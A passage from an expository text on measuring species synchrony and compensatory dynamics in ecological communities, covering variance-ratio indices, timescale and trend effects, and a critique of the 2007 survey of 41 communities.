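The correlation between any two species is the same in every row, yet VR and η rise while φ falls. η measures how each species correlates with the sum of all the others. In that sum, the species' independent fluctuations partly cancel, so shared fluctuations make up more of the total. As species are added, η levels off at the square root of the pairwise correlation, here about 0.32. If a study finds that synchrony increases with richness when measured by η but decreases when measured by φ, the pairwise correlation may be the same at every level of richness.

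Which index to use depends on the question. VR directly measures compensatory dynamics in the sense of a negative sum of covariances. φ measures how much steadier the total is than its average species, whatever the reason, including averaging. η shows whether a typical species tends to move with or against the rest of the community, and its weighted form does the same for a typical unit of abundance. Picó and colleagues found in 2026 that conclusions about real communities can change with the index.

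### Refinements and software

Substituting the formula that links φ to VR into the identity for the total's CV separates averaging from covariance:

CV(total) = √VR × √(Σ var(xᵢ) / (Σ sd(xᵢ))²) × Σ (mᵢ/m) CV(xᵢ).

From right to left, the factors are the variability of the average species, the reduction that averaging alone would bring, and the effect of the covariances. For A and B, averaging lowers the CV from 0.224 to 0.158, and offsetting lowers it further to 0.1. If each of the fifty weakly correlated species also had a CV of 0.224, averaging would lower it to 0.032 and the positive covariances would raise it to 0.077. The factors are still calculated from variances and covariances, so they share the difficulty that competition can alter both. *A unified framework for partitioning the drivers of stability of ecological communities* (Segrestin, Götzenberger and colleagues, 2024) gives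 a general method for dividing stability among its drivers, which the R package comstab applies.

A different refinement is to measure the synchrony of species' responses to the environment instead of the synchrony of their abundances. de Mazancourt, Isbell and colleagues (2013), in *Predicting ecosystem stability from community composition and biodiversity*, estimated each plant species' response from the way its growth rate varied between years when it grew alone. They then predicted the squared CV of a mixture's total biomass as the sum of three terms:

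- The first is the synchrony of the species' responses, on a scale from 0 to 1, multiplied by the average variance that the environment causes.
- The second comes from demographic stochasticity, the chance differences between individuals in birth and death. It shrinks as total biomass grows, because chance matters less in larger populations.
- The third comes from observation error, which is smaller when no single species dominates and when researchers take more samples.

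In four long-term grassland experiments, this prediction explained between 22% and 75% of the variation in the total's CV. Richness stabilized the total mainly by increasing biomass, which reduced demographic stochasticity, rather than by making species' responses less synchronous. To keep the model usable with short records, de Mazancourt and colleagues assumed that competition affects species' average abundances but not their changes from year to year. In simulations, the prediction was very accurate when few species competed and less accurate when all of them did.

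Gross and colleagues, whose analysis includes the same four experiments, object to that assumption. They point out that a theory in which interactions cannot affect the variance of the total could not have revealed such an effect. They also found no association between how synchronous species were when growing alone and how strongly richness stabilized the total, which is hard to reconcile with theories that attribute the stabilization to differences in species' responses to the environment. But most of the grassland experiments cover only a few generations of plants, and they admit that the fluctuations of species growing alone are an indirect measure of those responses.

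The synchrony function in the R package codyn takes a table of species, times and abundances and returns one value for a single plot, or one for each replicate plot. According to codyn's *Species synchrony* page, the function calculates φ unless the user selects the metric "Gross", which gives η. The page lists no weighted version of η. The aquatic study described above used this function, and a paper that reports "synchrony" from codyn without further detail has probably reported φ. To compare φ between communities with different numbers of species, a reader also needs the value it would have if the species fluctuated independently, Σ var(xᵢ) / (Σ sd(xᵢ))², which requires the species' variances.

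All of these indices are based on squared distances from the mean, so a few extreme years can dominate them. If a total is 100 in nineteen years and 200 in the twentieth, the last year accounts for 95% of the variance. *A continuum of information-based temporal stability measures and their decomposition* raises this objection to the CV and proposes replacing the single number with a family of stability measures. These measures are modeled on Hill numbers, which are diversity measures with a parameter q that sets how much weight common species receive relative to rare ones.

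## Synchrony that depends on timescale, trend or extremes

Two species can rise and fall together from one year to the next and still offset each other over a decade. VR, φ and η can't show this because each reduces a whole record to one number. For example, species A and B have a VR of 0.4, which is the average of perfect synchrony on a two-year cycle and perfect offsetting on a four-year cycle.

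### Splitting a record into cycles

Each wave that makes up a series has a timescale, which is the length of one cycle. Four years of data can be split into a two-year wave and a four-year wave. Adding A's deviations from its mean in years 1 and 3, subtracting those in years 2 and 4, and dividing by four gives 1, so the two-year wave puts A one above its mean in odd years and one below it in even years. The rest of A's variation is its four-year part.

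| Year | A, two-year part | A, four-year part | B, two-year part | B, four-year part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | −2 |
| 2 | −1 | 2 | −1 | −2 |
| 3 | 1 | −2 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | −1 | −2 | −1 | 2 |

The two-year parts of A and B are identical, and their four-year parts are opposites. The product of any two-year part and any four-year part averages zero over the record, so the variances and covariances of the parts add up to those of the whole series. A power spectrum breaks down a series' variance by cycle length, and a cospectrum does the same for the covariance of two series. We can therefore calculate a separate VR for each cycle length.

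| Cycle | Variance of A | Variance of B | Covariance | VR | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two years | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.2 |
| Four years | 4 | 4 | −4 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Whole record | 5 | 5 | −3 | 0.4 | 1 |

Each cycle's ratio is weighted by its share of the species' summed variance, here 2/10 and 8/10. The weighted average is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.4, which is the VR of the whole record.

The timescale-specific variance ratio of Zhao and colleagues applies the same steps to any number of species and years. Writing σ for the timescale,

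VR(σ) = var(total at σ) / Σ var(xᵢ at σ), with weight w(σ) = Σ var(xᵢ at σ) / Σ var(xᵢ),

and the sum of w(σ) × VR(σ) over all timescales is the ordinary VR. The method gives values for cycles that fit into the record a whole number of times. For twenty annual counts, these are cycles of 20, 10, 6.7, 5 and 4 years and so on down to 2.

Zhao and colleagues tried to split φ in the same way but found no version they considered fit for real data. The denominator of φ contains products of different species' standard deviations, which generally do not add up across timescales. If one species had only a two-year cycle and another only a four-year cycle, the product of their standard deviations would be positive for the whole record but zero on each timescale.

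The ratio for a single timescale is unreliable. In Zhao and colleagues' five artificial series, the ratio is 5 for the shared three-year cycle and about 0.63 for the ten-year cycle. They interpret the ten-year value as offsetting, but they had given the ten-year waves random timing, and five waves with random timing produce a ratio that low nearly half the time. With real data, they therefore averaged the ratios within two bands: cycles shorter than four years and cycles of four years or more.

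The four-year threshold comes from an earlier study of aphids. A four-year cycle has half the frequency of the fastest cycle detectable in annual counts. Four years is also the cycle length at which the correlation between one year and the next changes from negative to positive. The correlation is −0.5 for a three-year wave, zero for a four-year wave and 0.81 for a ten-year wave.

### Fast and slow fluctuations in six grasslands

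Zhao and colleagues applied the method to 150 unmanipulated plots at six grassland sites in the United States, using records of 11 to 30 years that Hallett and colleagues had compiled. VR for the whole record ranged from 0.08 to 1.98 and was below 1 in 72.7% of the plots, significantly more than half in a binomial test. But one half is a slightly low benchmark. VR has a skewed distribution, so a community of many independent species has a value below 1 in about 55% of records this long. Plots at the same site also share weather and soil, so they are not independent, and Zhao and colleagues therefore call their p-values "nominal".

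At all six sites, species varied more on long cycles than on short ones, so the ordinary variance ratio (VR) mostly reflects the slow fluctuations. The strength of offsetting differed between long and short cycles at only two sites, Jasper Ridge in California and the Kellogg Biological Station in Michigan. Ratios at both sites tended to be below 1 on both kinds of cycle, and lower on long ones. At Kellogg, the stronger offsetting on long cycles cancelled out the species' greater variability on those cycles, so the total varied about as much on long cycles as on short ones. At Jasper Ridge, the species' slow fluctuations were much larger than their fast ones, and the stronger offsetting reduced this difference in the total but did not remove it.

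The other four sites, in Kansas and New Mexico, showed no average difference between the bands, but every site had some plots that were synchronous in one band and compensatory in the other. One plot at Jasper Ridge had an overall VR of 0.457, which would normally count as clear compensatory dynamics, but its VR was above 1 on short cycles and below 1 on long ones.

To test individual plots, Zhao and colleagues shuffled the years but kept all the species' values for a given year together. This leaves the overall VR unchanged but removes any real difference between fast and slow fluctuations. At Jasper Ridge and at Jornada in New Mexico, far more plots showed a significant difference than chance would produce.

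Zhao and colleagues speculate that grassland plants offset one another more than lake plankton do because the plants compete for a limited area of ground. They also suggest that a grassland has more species, so some are likely to respond differently to the weather. They cannot test either idea with their data.

### What the interval between counts can reveal

The ordinary VR of counts averaged over two years, or five, does not measure synchrony on cycles of that length, because averaging removes those cycles. In the example of A and B, averaging over pairs of years gives A values of 12 and 8 and B values of 8 and 12. The total is constant, so VR is 0. This VR reflects the slower cycle, which remains after averaging, and misses the perfect synchrony of the two species on the two-year cycle.

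Zhao and colleagues' general rule is that if observers count once every interval s, or average their counts over that interval, VR combines all timescales of 2s and longer. Detecting a cycle takes at least two observations, one of the high part and one of the low part, so annual counts cannot resolve cycles shorter than two years.

Without averaging, faster cycles look like slower ones in the data. A 16-month cycle counted once a year produces the same values as a four-year cycle. No method can measure a cycle longer than the record, and Zhao and colleagues' R package, tsvr, needs a little over ten equally spaced observations.

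### Lakes and ponds

Plankton reproduce quickly and researchers can sample them every week or two, so lake data show cycles that annual plant counts miss. Vasseur and Gaedke (2007) compared the power spectrum of the whole plankton community in Lake Constance with the average spectrum of its member populations. As Gonzalez and Loreau explain, a peak that appears in the populations' spectrum but not in the community's marks a timescale on which the populations' fluctuations cancel out. In the two-species example, the four-year cycle accounts for 80% of each species' variance and none of the variance in their total. Vasseur and Gaedke expressed the comparison as a ratio that runs from 0 for perfect offsetting to 1 for perfect correlation. They found compensatory dynamics among phytoplankton and among crustaceans on cycles shorter than a year, and synchrony on others.

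The offsetting was also seasonal. According to *A seasonal alternation of coherent and compensatory dynamics occurs in phytoplankton* (2005), edible and less edible algae in the lake offset each other in summer and autumn, when grazing and nutrient shortages both limit their growth.

A power spectrum describes the whole record, so it cannot show that offsetting comes and goes. Wavelet analysis can, because it replaces the endless sine wave with a short wave that dies away on both sides. The short wave is moved along the series and stretched to match longer cycles, which gives the strength and phase of a species' fluctuations at each date and timescale. Cazelles, Chavez and colleagues recommend the method in *Wavelet analysis of ecological time series* (2008) for systems with short-lived episodes, which are common in ecology.

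The ecologist Timothy Keitt used wavelets to define the modulus ratio. At a given date and timescale, it is

|Σ wᵢ| / Σ |wᵢ|,

where wᵢ is the wavelet value for species i and the vertical bars mean its strength regardless of phase. Both the top and the bottom are averages over neighbouring dates. The ratio is 1 if all the species peak together and 0 if their fluctuations cancel. For A and B, the same calculation with ordinary waves gives 1 on the two-year cycle and 0 on the four-year cycle.

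At a single timescale, the modulus ratio is close to √φ, so it also falls as species are added, to roughly 0.1 for sixty independent, equally variable species. Barraquand and colleagues applied the ratio to 35 years of monthly counts of the 60 most frequent birds in a French coastal reserve. To account for the effect of species number, they compared each value with those from 1,000 randomized versions of the data that kept every species' spectrum. Synchrony dominated, and abundances covaried negatively only on scales of a few months or of several years. A survey of 58 lakes used the same kind of ratio.

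Researchers acidified one of the two basins of Little Rock Lake in Wisconsin and kept the other as a reference. Gonzalez and Loreau describe early studies that used the variance ratio and found neither synchrony nor offsetting in the animal plankton as a whole. Within the copepods and the cladocerans, two groups of small crustaceans, the abundances of some pairs of species rose and fell together in the reference basin but changed in opposite directions when the water became more acidic. Keitt and Fischer (2006) then used wavelets and found this change among plant-eating cladocerans, which became strongly negatively correlated on cycles of four to seven years.

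At the level of the whole community, however, acidification made the plankton more synchronous. Timothy Keitt of the University of Texas at Austin (2008), in *Coherent ecological dynamics induced by large-scale disturbance*, found a large increase in the seasonal swings of total biomass. The lost species included those that dominated in the cold season, while the acid-tolerant species that replaced them all peaked in the warm season. Replacing sensitive species with tolerant ones that have similar roles should steady total biomass, and the community did show compensation over the years, but it lost its compensatory dynamics within the year.

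Downing, Brown and colleagues (2008), in *Environmental Fluctuations Induce Scale-Dependent Compensation and Increase Stability in Plankton Ecosystems*, studied zooplankton in experimental ponds, some of which received repeated nutrient pulses. Zooplankton groups were asynchronous only on cycles of about 80 days, and only in ponds with recurring pulses. Synchrony dominated on cycles of about 10 days and in ponds with constant conditions. Gonzalez and Loreau report that the short-cycle synchrony matched the timing of the pulses, and suggest that the slower compensation came from complex food-web interactions. Although the pulses disturbed the ponds in the short term, the reduced synchrony made zooplankton numbers and the ponds' productivity steadier.

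### How one community can do both

Shoemaker, Hallett and colleagues (2022), in *The long and the short of it*, simulated two competing species to find out what could make synchrony depend on timescale. The simplest cause is two environmental drivers, a fast one to which both species respond alike and a slow one to which they respond in opposite ways. The species are then synchronous on short cycles and compensatory on long ones. The ordinary VR gave more weight to long cycles, so it largely missed the synchrony on short ones, as it does for A and B.

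They looked for the same pattern among wildflowers at Jasper Ridge, where gophers regularly clear small patches of ground. They selected 85 records of 17 to 35 years in which *Plantago erecta* and *Microseris douglasii* were both fairly common just before a gopher disturbance. The two species were synchronous on short cycles and compensatory on long ones, as predicted. But each record began with a disturbance that destroyed both plants, so the choice of data favoured synchrony on short cycles. Rainfall, the slow driver, also fits the model only loosely. *Plantago* does better in dry years, but *Microseris* has no discernible response to rainfall, so rainfall alone would leave the two species uncorrelated rather than compensatory. Something else, perhaps competition between them, must have contributed.

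Synchrony can also differ between timescales because species grow at different rates, even if they respond to the environment in the same direction. A slow-growing species lags behind a fast one, and the effect of the lag depends on the length of the cycle. If two species fluctuate in equal waves and one follows a year behind the other, VR is 0 on a two-year cycle, 1 on a four-year cycle and 1.95 on a twenty-year cycle. In Shoemaker and colleagues' simulation, a slow species paired with a fast one produced compensatory dynamics on every timescale. At Jasper Ridge, *Plantago* recovered quickly from gophers and the perennial grass *Elymus glaucus* recovered slowly. The two were synchronous on short cycles, because gophers reduced both, and compensatory on long ones.

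Shoemaker and colleagues also simulated movement between places and a change in climate. In the first simulation, one habitat patch had a fast driver that affected the species alike, and another had a slow driver that affected them in opposite ways. When individuals moved between the patches, both patterns appeared in both patches, so the dynamics of a single plot may partly reflect conditions elsewhere. In the climate simulation, one species responded to temperature at all times and the other only above a threshold. At first, temperature seldom crossed the threshold, and competition made the species offset each other on long cycles. After average temperature rose, both species responded most of the time and became synchronous on every timescale.

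These are models of two species driven by smooth, regular waves, so they show that each mechanism can work but not how often it does in nature. Field evidence that causes differ by timescale is stronger for spatial synchrony. *Insights Into Spatial Synchrony Enabled by Long‐Term Data* (2025) reports that winter extremes, temperatures during larval development and planting dates explained 91% of the synchrony between places in an agricultural pest in Sweden on cycles of 7 to 11 years, but only 30% on cycles of 2 to 4 years.

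### Opposite trends

If one species increases for decades while another declines, their covariance can be negative even if they respond to each year's weather in the same way. In this invented record, species G gains two individuals a year on average and species H loses two.

| Year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Species G | 16 | 12 | 14 | 22 | 18 | 26 | 28 | 24 |
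| Species H | 30 | 22 | 20 | 24 | 16 | 20 | 18 | 10 |
| Total | 46 | 34 | 34 | 46 | 34 | 46 | 46 | 34 |

Each species has a variance of 30 and the total has a variance of 36, so VR is 0.6. But in every year both species are three above their trend lines or both are three below. Their year-to-year fluctuations are perfectly synchronous, and VR is below 1 only because their trends are opposite.

Picó and colleagues describe two remedies that Lepš and colleagues proposed in 2019. One splits synchrony into a part due to trends and a part due to fluctuations. It starts from

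S = 2 Σ cov(xᵢ, xⱼ) / Σ var(xᵢ),

which is simply VR − 1. A straight line fitted to each species then divides its values into a trend and a remainder. Replacing the covariances with those of the trend lines gives one part of S, and using the covariances of the remainders gives the other. For G and H, S is −0.4, made up of −0.7 from the trends and +0.3 from the fluctuations.

The +0.3 is small, even though the species' fluctuations match exactly, because S divides by each species' full variance, and the trend accounts for 70% of that. A VR calculated from the remainders alone would be 2, the maximum for two species.

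The decomposition doesn't work for φ or η. For these, Lepš and colleagues replace the ordinary variance with one based on three-year windows:

T3 = Σ (xᵢ − 2xᵢ₊₁ + xᵢ₊₂)² / (6(n − 2)),

where i is now the year and n the number of years. The expression in brackets is zero whenever three successive values lie on a straight line, so a steady trend contributes nothing. Dividing by 6 makes T3 match the ordinary variance, on average, when successive years are independent. T3 is 12 for G, 12 for H and 48 for their total, so φ is 48/(2√12)², or 1.

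T3 removes trends, but it also gives less weight to slow fluctuations. A two-year cycle contributes four times as much to it as a four-year cycle with the same variance, and about 110 times as much as a ten-year cycle. In a community with fast synchrony and slow offsetting, an index based on T3 will therefore mostly reflect the synchrony. The ordinary VR will tend to reflect the offsetting if the slow fluctuations are larger, as in the grasslands.

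Detrending can also remove a cycle that the record is too short to show. A researcher who had only the first four counts of species A would see a perfectly straight decline, and detrending would remove all of A's variation. According to Zhao and colleagues, a fluctuation looks just like a trend when its period is longer than about twice the length of the record. They did not detrend their grassland data, partly because studies that use VR traditionally do not.

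Whether to remove trends should depend on the question. If a farmer wants to know whether the total harvest held steady over the whole period, the trends are relevant, because G's rise made up for H's decline. They obscure the answer if an ecologist wants to know whether species respond alike to a drought. When Picó and colleagues analysed their vertebrate communities with and without detrending, some of the estimated links between synchrony, the number of species and stability changed in size and even in sign.

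### Synchrony only in extreme years

Species may also be linked only in their worst years or only in their best ones. A severe drought might kill most of the plants in a meadow, while in ordinary years each species depends on something different. Ghosh, Reuman and colleagues have studied such patterns, called tail association after the tails, or extremes, of a distribution. Covariance averages over all years, so it cannot distinguish a link in bad years from a link in good ones.

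The two invented communities below contain the same six values for every species, in different orders.

| Year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Species J | 4 | 16 | 7 | 10 | 13 | 10 |
| Species K | 4 | 7 | 16 | 13 | 10 | 10 |
| Total of J and K | 8 | 23 | 23 | 23 | 23 | 20 |
| Species L | 16 | 4 | 13 | 10 | 7 | 10 |
| Species M | 16 | 13 | 4 | 7 | 10 | 10 |
| Total of L and M | 32 | 17 | 17 | 17 | 17 | 20 |

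In both communities the covariance is zero, VR is 1, φ is 0.5, η is 0 and the total has a mean of 20 and a variance of 30. But J and K reach their lowest values in the same year, when their total falls to 8, whereas L and M reach their highest values together and their total never drops below 17. An animal that needs at least 15 units of food a year would starve in the first community and survive in the second.

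The covariance is zero in both cases because one extreme year cancels the rest. For J and K, the product of the two species' distances from their means is +36 in year 1 and −18 in each of years 2 and 3. Looking separately at the years in which both species are below their means, and at those in which both are above, would reveal the link. The skewness of the total would also reveal it. Skewness is the average cubed distance from the mean, divided by the cube of the standard deviation. Unlike squares, cubes keep their sign, so crashes lower the skewness and booms raise it. The skewness is −1.6 for J and K and +1.6 for L and M. It would be zero for independent species with these symmetrical sets of values.

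Splitting the record by timescale doesn't solve this problem, because a power spectrum spreads a single extreme event, such as a plankton bloom, across all cycle lengths. The greater difficulty is that extreme years are rare. A twenty-year record may contain only one or two severe droughts, too few to tell whether species usually crash together in droughts or did so once by chance.

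## The 2007 survey of 41 communities

Population ecologists have long disagreed about what controls the size of a single population. Some emphasize density dependence, in which a population grows more slowly as crowding increases competition for food and space. Others think outside influences such as temperature and rainfall matter more. In *Compensatory dynamics are rare in natural ecological communities*, Houlahan and colleagues extended this debate to whole communities, considering competition between species instead of crowding within one.

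The survey was also meant to address Hubbell's neutral theory. Competition theory usually assumes that species differ in how well they use resources, and neutral theory assumes that they do not, but both predict negative covariances. Competition should make the covariances negative on average, by an amount that depends on its strength, while neutral theory's zero-sum assumption requires a variance ratio (VR) of 0. A community with a VR of 0.7 would therefore be consistent with competition but not with the zero-sum assumption.

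### The counts and the measure

The survey covered 41 natural communities of plants and animals at a range of spatial scales. Gonzalez and Loreau called it the most extensive review of compensatory dynamics up to 2009. They report that Houlahan and colleagues used the variance ratio and that 31 of the 41 values were "greater than zero".

That description cannot be literally right. VR is one variance divided by a sum of others, so it is never negative, and it is 0 only if the total never changes. If only 31 ratios were above zero, the other ten communities would have had constant totals. In the published abstract, Houlahan and colleagues refer to "measures of community covariance", which can be negative. Most likely, the covariances summed to more than zero in the 31 communities, so that VR was above 1, and to zero or less in the other ten.

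This count does not depend on how the covariances are scaled, because dividing their sum by the summed variances, or by the number of pairs, changes the size of the result but never its sign. Averages across communities are less robust because they depend on size as well as sign. If four communities have a VR of 0.5 and a fifth has a VR of 5, the mean is 1.4, although species offset one another in four of the five.

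Converting covariances to correlations can also change the sign of the sum. Suppose two common species each have a variance of 100 and a covariance of −50, and three rare species each have a variance of 1 and are perfectly correlated with one another but independent of the common ones. The covariances sum to −50 + 3 = −47, and the correlations sum to −0.5 + 3 = 2.5. This community would count as compensatory by its covariances but synchronous by its correlations, so the number 31 depends on using covariances, which give the common species most of the weight.

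Sources also differ on the number of communities. An abstract on Treesearch, the publications site of the US Forest Service, gives 36, not the published 41. The same record lists 11 authors, whereas the citation record at Rothamsted Research, a British agricultural institute, lists 18. The simplest explanation is that the Treesearch abstract describes an earlier draft, before more authors and five more data sets were added.

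Houlahan and colleagues conclude in the Treesearch abstract that few communities behave as the zero-sum assumption requires. In the published abstract, they go further and conclude that the environment matters more than competition.

### From covariances to causes

The published argument has four steps:

1. If competition drives year-to-year changes in abundance, a rise in one species should generally come with falls in others.
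2. Species within a community should then covary negatively on average.
3. In the 41 communities, species tended to covary positively.
4. Competition is therefore less important than factors such as temperature and rainfall in driving year-to-year changes.

Positive covariances are evidence against strong competition if strong competition must produce negative ones. Ranta and colleagues soon challenged that assumption with simulated communities, and Houlahan, Cottenie and colleagues replied in *The utility of covariances* (2008).

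Even if the condition holds, attributing positive covariances to temperature and rainfall also assumes that nothing else makes species rise and fall together. A shared predator could do so. If foxes become scarce, voles, mice and rabbits may all increase in the same year, even if the weather has no effect on them. Positive covariances are evidence of some shared influence, but identifying that influence requires separate evidence.

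The conclusion about zero-sum dynamics needs less support. A fixed total forces the covariances to sum to less than zero, so a positive sum in the true abundances rules it out. The total can still vary a good deal when the sum is negative, so even the ten remaining communities may not have been close to zero-sum.

Observers rarely count every individual, and the resulting errors, which affect each species separately, push VR towards 1 but not past it. Suppose a community always holds exactly 1,000 animals of ten species, each species averages 100 with a standard deviation of 30, and a survey detects each animal with a probability of one in ten. The species' true fluctuations contribute 90 to the summed variance of the counts, and chance in detection contributes another 90. The total count also has a variance of 90, all of it from detection. VR is therefore 0.5 in the data, although it is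 0 in the community. Such errors could hide a fixed total, but they cannot explain why most of the sums were positive.

Rejecting a fixed community size also leaves much of neutral theory intact. *Non‐zero‐sum neutrality test for the tropical rain forest community* treats constant community size as an auxiliary assumption of Hubbell's model, separate from the central idea that individuals of all species have the same prospects. A community can grow and shrink while its species remain equivalent. The survey's result is a problem for Hubbell's version of the theory, but it does not show that species differ in their prospects.

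### What a null test would have added

Gonzalez and Loreau object that Houlahan and colleagues did not compare any of the 41 values with chance. A community with a VR of 1.3 would count among the 31, and one with a VR of 0.8 among the ten, yet by the earlier chi-square calculation for 20 samples, neither value would be good evidence against independence. A null test would have separated the clearly synchronous and clearly compensatory communities from those too close to call. Without one, we cannot tell how many of the ten showed real offsetting, and so how rare compensatory dynamics were.

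The objection is weaker against the overall pattern. If positive and negative sums were equally likely, 31 or more positive values out of 41 would occur about once in 1,400 surveys. Independent species produce slightly fewer positive sums than negative ones, so the true chance is lower still. Autocorrelation makes extreme ratios common in single records, but it doesn't help to explain the pattern because it spreads the ratios in both directions without favouring values above 1.

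This calculation treats the 41 data sets as independent, but if some of them followed the same species in neighbouring plots, their signs would tend to agree. Suppose the 41 were equivalent to only 20 independent data sets, with 15 of them positive. If positive and negative sums were equally likely, the chance of at least 15 positives would be about one in fifty, which is still fairly good evidence that positive sums predominate.

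Neither the sign count nor a null test would detect a problem that affects all the counts in a year. In a community of twenty independent species, each with a mean of 10 and a variance of 5 like species A and B, VR is 1. It rises to 4.1 if observer effort varies between years with a standard deviation of 10% of its mean and the counts vary in proportion. A shuffling test would then correctly detect synchrony in the counts, even though the animals' abundances vary independently. Standard protocols reduce this risk, but small differences in effort matter most in communities with many species, because they add a little positive covariance to every pair.

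### Which communities were in the sample

Long ecological records exist where someone chose to start counting and others continued, so no collection of them is a random sample of nature. Gonzalez and Loreau point out that the survey used data sets from Portal, the Arizona desert site where researchers removed kangaroo rats, but left out the small mammals, which they consider one of the best examples of competition shaping a community. The omission is odd because Morgan Ernest, lead author of the 2008 zero-sum study, also co-wrote the survey.

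Including the Portal rodents would have made little difference to the count. If their sum were negative, 31 of 42 values would still be positive. Nine negative data sets would have to be added to the original 41 before chance could produce so many positive values more than one time in twenty. The pocket mouse that took over from the kangaroo rats is also an example of compensation after a lasting change, which the survey was not designed to measure. The omission matters more as a warning about selection, because the survey represents only the kinds of community in its sample.

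Gonzalez and Loreau also recommend adding large sets of lake plankton data and records from the distant past, to cover a wider range of timescales and places. Many of the researchers who did the 2007 survey later assembled a larger collection of 91 data sets, including small mammals and zooplankton, for a different purpose. *Negative relationships between species richness and temporal variability are common but weak* used it to compare the number of species in a community with how much its abundances vary.

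### Whether the species were competitors

The argument about competition applies to species that compete, but a data set usually includes every species the counting method picks up. A light trap, for example, catches moths whose caterpillars eat grass along with moths whose caterpillars eat oak leaves. The two groups may barely compete, and their numbers may rise and fall with the same warm nights.

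The more pairs of noncompeting species a data set includes, the harder it is to detect competition. For example, suppose thirty species with equal variances form five groups of six, with competition only inside each group. Only 75 of the 435 pairs are then competitors. If competing pairs have a correlation of −0.1 and all other pairs have a correlation of 0.05 from shared weather, the correlations sum to −7.5 + 18, or 10.5. VR is then 1.7, so the community as a whole is synchronous even though every competing pair is negatively correlated.

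Ecologists disagree about how to choose a better set of species. Gonzalez and Loreau, along with Vasseur and Gaedke, favoured looking for compensation among closely related species, on timescales too short for the seasons to synchronise them. Barraquand and colleagues instead suggest looking between functional groups, which have different ecological roles, and over long timescales, for example more than five years if the seasons are the main driver. Species with similar roles may compete more strongly, but they are also likely to suffer in the same years. If Barraquand and colleagues are right, restricting the survey to close competitors would not have revealed much more compensation.

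*Null model analyses of temporal patterns of bird assemblages* narrowed the comparison in this way by testing foraging guilds, which are groups of species that find food in similar ways, as well as whole assemblages. It found mostly positive or random associations, which agrees with the survey that negative associations are scarce. The null model was useful because some associations that would otherwise count as positive or negative were indistinguishable from chance.

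The area a survey covers also matters, because plants compete with their neighbours but a drought affects a whole region. Suppose that in each plot, species A and B each have a variance of 5, and a covariance of −3 because they compete, and that these fluctuations are independent from plot to plot. Regional weather adds a shared fluctuation with a variance of 1 to both species in every plot. The table shows the result of averaging the counts over more and more plots.

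| Plots averaged | Variance of each species | Covariance | VR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | −2 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 2.25 | 0.25 | 1.11 |
| 100 | 1.05 | 0.97 | 1.92 |

In a single plot, the two species offset each other. Summed over four plots, they already covary positively, and over a hundred they look almost perfectly synchronous, although competition within each plot is as strong as before. This happens because local fluctuations average out across plots, while the fluctuation shared by all plots remains. The 41 communities spanned a range of spatial scales, so positive values from a large area and a small plot are not equally good evidence about competition.

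### One value for each record

Houlahan and colleagues framed their question in terms of year-to-year changes, but a covariance over a whole record also includes slow swings and trends. In the earlier example of species G and H, opposite trends hid synchrony. Shared trends can also hide compensation. Suppose both species gain two individuals a year on average, and every year one is three above its trend line while the other is three below. Each has a variance of 30, of which 21 comes from the trend and 9 from the yearly fluctuations. The covariance is 21 − 9, or 12, so VR is 1.4. A survey that looked only at the sign of the covariance would record this pair as synchronous, although their fluctuations around the trend cancel exactly every year.

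Gonzalez and Loreau make a similar objection about cycles, since a single ratio for each community can miss offsetting that is confined to some timescales, as it was in the lakes. The direction of any resulting error is hard to predict. A slow trend or strong seasonal cycle shared by the species would have hidden offsetting on other timescales, while opposing trends would have hidden synchrony, as may have happened in some of the ten communities without a positive sum.

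## Whether positive covariance shows that competition is weak

The 2007 survey's argument depends on the premise that competition strong enough to drive yearly changes makes species covary negatively. If strong competitors can covary positively, the survey's positive sums are poor evidence that competition is weak.

### The exchange in *Oikos*

Ranta, Kaitala and colleagues (2008), in *Detecting compensatory dynamics in competitive communities under environmental forcing*, tested whether covariance reveals the strength of competition, using simulated communities in which they set that strength themselves. Negative covariance could be absent among strong competitors and present among species that did not compete at all. They concluded that covariances cannot be used to infer competition or environmental forcing unless one already knows a good deal about the species and how their environment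 varies. They suggested fitting explicit models of competition to the time series instead.

Some strongly competitive communities lack negative covariance, and negative covariance can arise without competition. Houlahan and colleagues replied in the same journal, *Oikos*, asking what each of these results shows and what the two imply for the method in general. A counter-reply followed.

Whether positive covariance is evidence of weak competition depends on how often strongly competitive communities show it. Suppose 30% of them had positive summed covariances. A survey of 41 such communities would find about 12, so the 31 that Houlahan and colleagues found would be good evidence that many of theirs were not strongly competitive. If the rate were 75%, we would expect about 31 even if all 41 were strongly competitive. A simulation can estimate this rate only for the kinds of community it simulates.

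The second result, that negative covariance can arise without competition, is less of a problem for the survey, which inferred weak competition from positive covariances. It matters only for the ten communities whose summed covariances were not positive, which need not be competitive either.

A statistic that is unreliable for one community can still be informative about forty, provided its errors are not all in the same direction. Here they may well be, because weather that affects many species alike raises the covariances in every community it reaches. Surveying more communities doesn't remove this bias.

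### Shared and opposed swings

Two species can offset each other at times and still have positive covariance. For example, species A has its usual counts, and a new partner, species P, moves with A in one swing and against it in another.

| Year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared swing | 2 | 2 | −2 | −2 |
| Opposed swing (added to A, subtracted from P) | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Species A | 13 | 11 | 9 | 7 |
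| Species P | 11 | 13 | 7 | 9 |
| Total | 24 | 24 | 16 | 16 |

The shared swing has a standard deviation of 2 and the opposed swing a standard deviation of 1. Each species therefore has a variance of 4 + 1 = 5, and their covariance is 4 − 1 = 3. The total has a variance of 16, so VR is 16/10 = 1.6, and an ecologist surveying the pair would record them as synchronous.

If both swings were shared, the two species would fluctuate identically and their total would have a variance of 20. The opposed swing cancels in the total, which lowers this variance by a fifth even though the covariance is well above zero. This reduction counts as compensatory dynamics only under the wider definition that Gonzalez and Loreau prefer, and only if the opposed swing comes from opposite responses to the environment.

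The table doesn't show whether A and P compete. The opposed swing could come from competition, or from A preferring cool years and P warm ones. If the sizes of the two swings were swapped, the covariance would be −3, which could also happen without competition.

### Why competition may leave the total's variance alone

Ives, Gross and Klug (1999) argued in *Stability and Variability in Competitive Communities* that competition generally does not make the community total steadier. They combined several theoretical analyses and found that the number and strength of competitive interactions can alter the variability of single species in various ways, but do not affect the variability of the community. Community variability depends instead on how differently the species respond to the environment. In Gonzalez and Loreau's account, the two effects of competition described earlier, on the covariances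 and on each species' own variance, cancel out.

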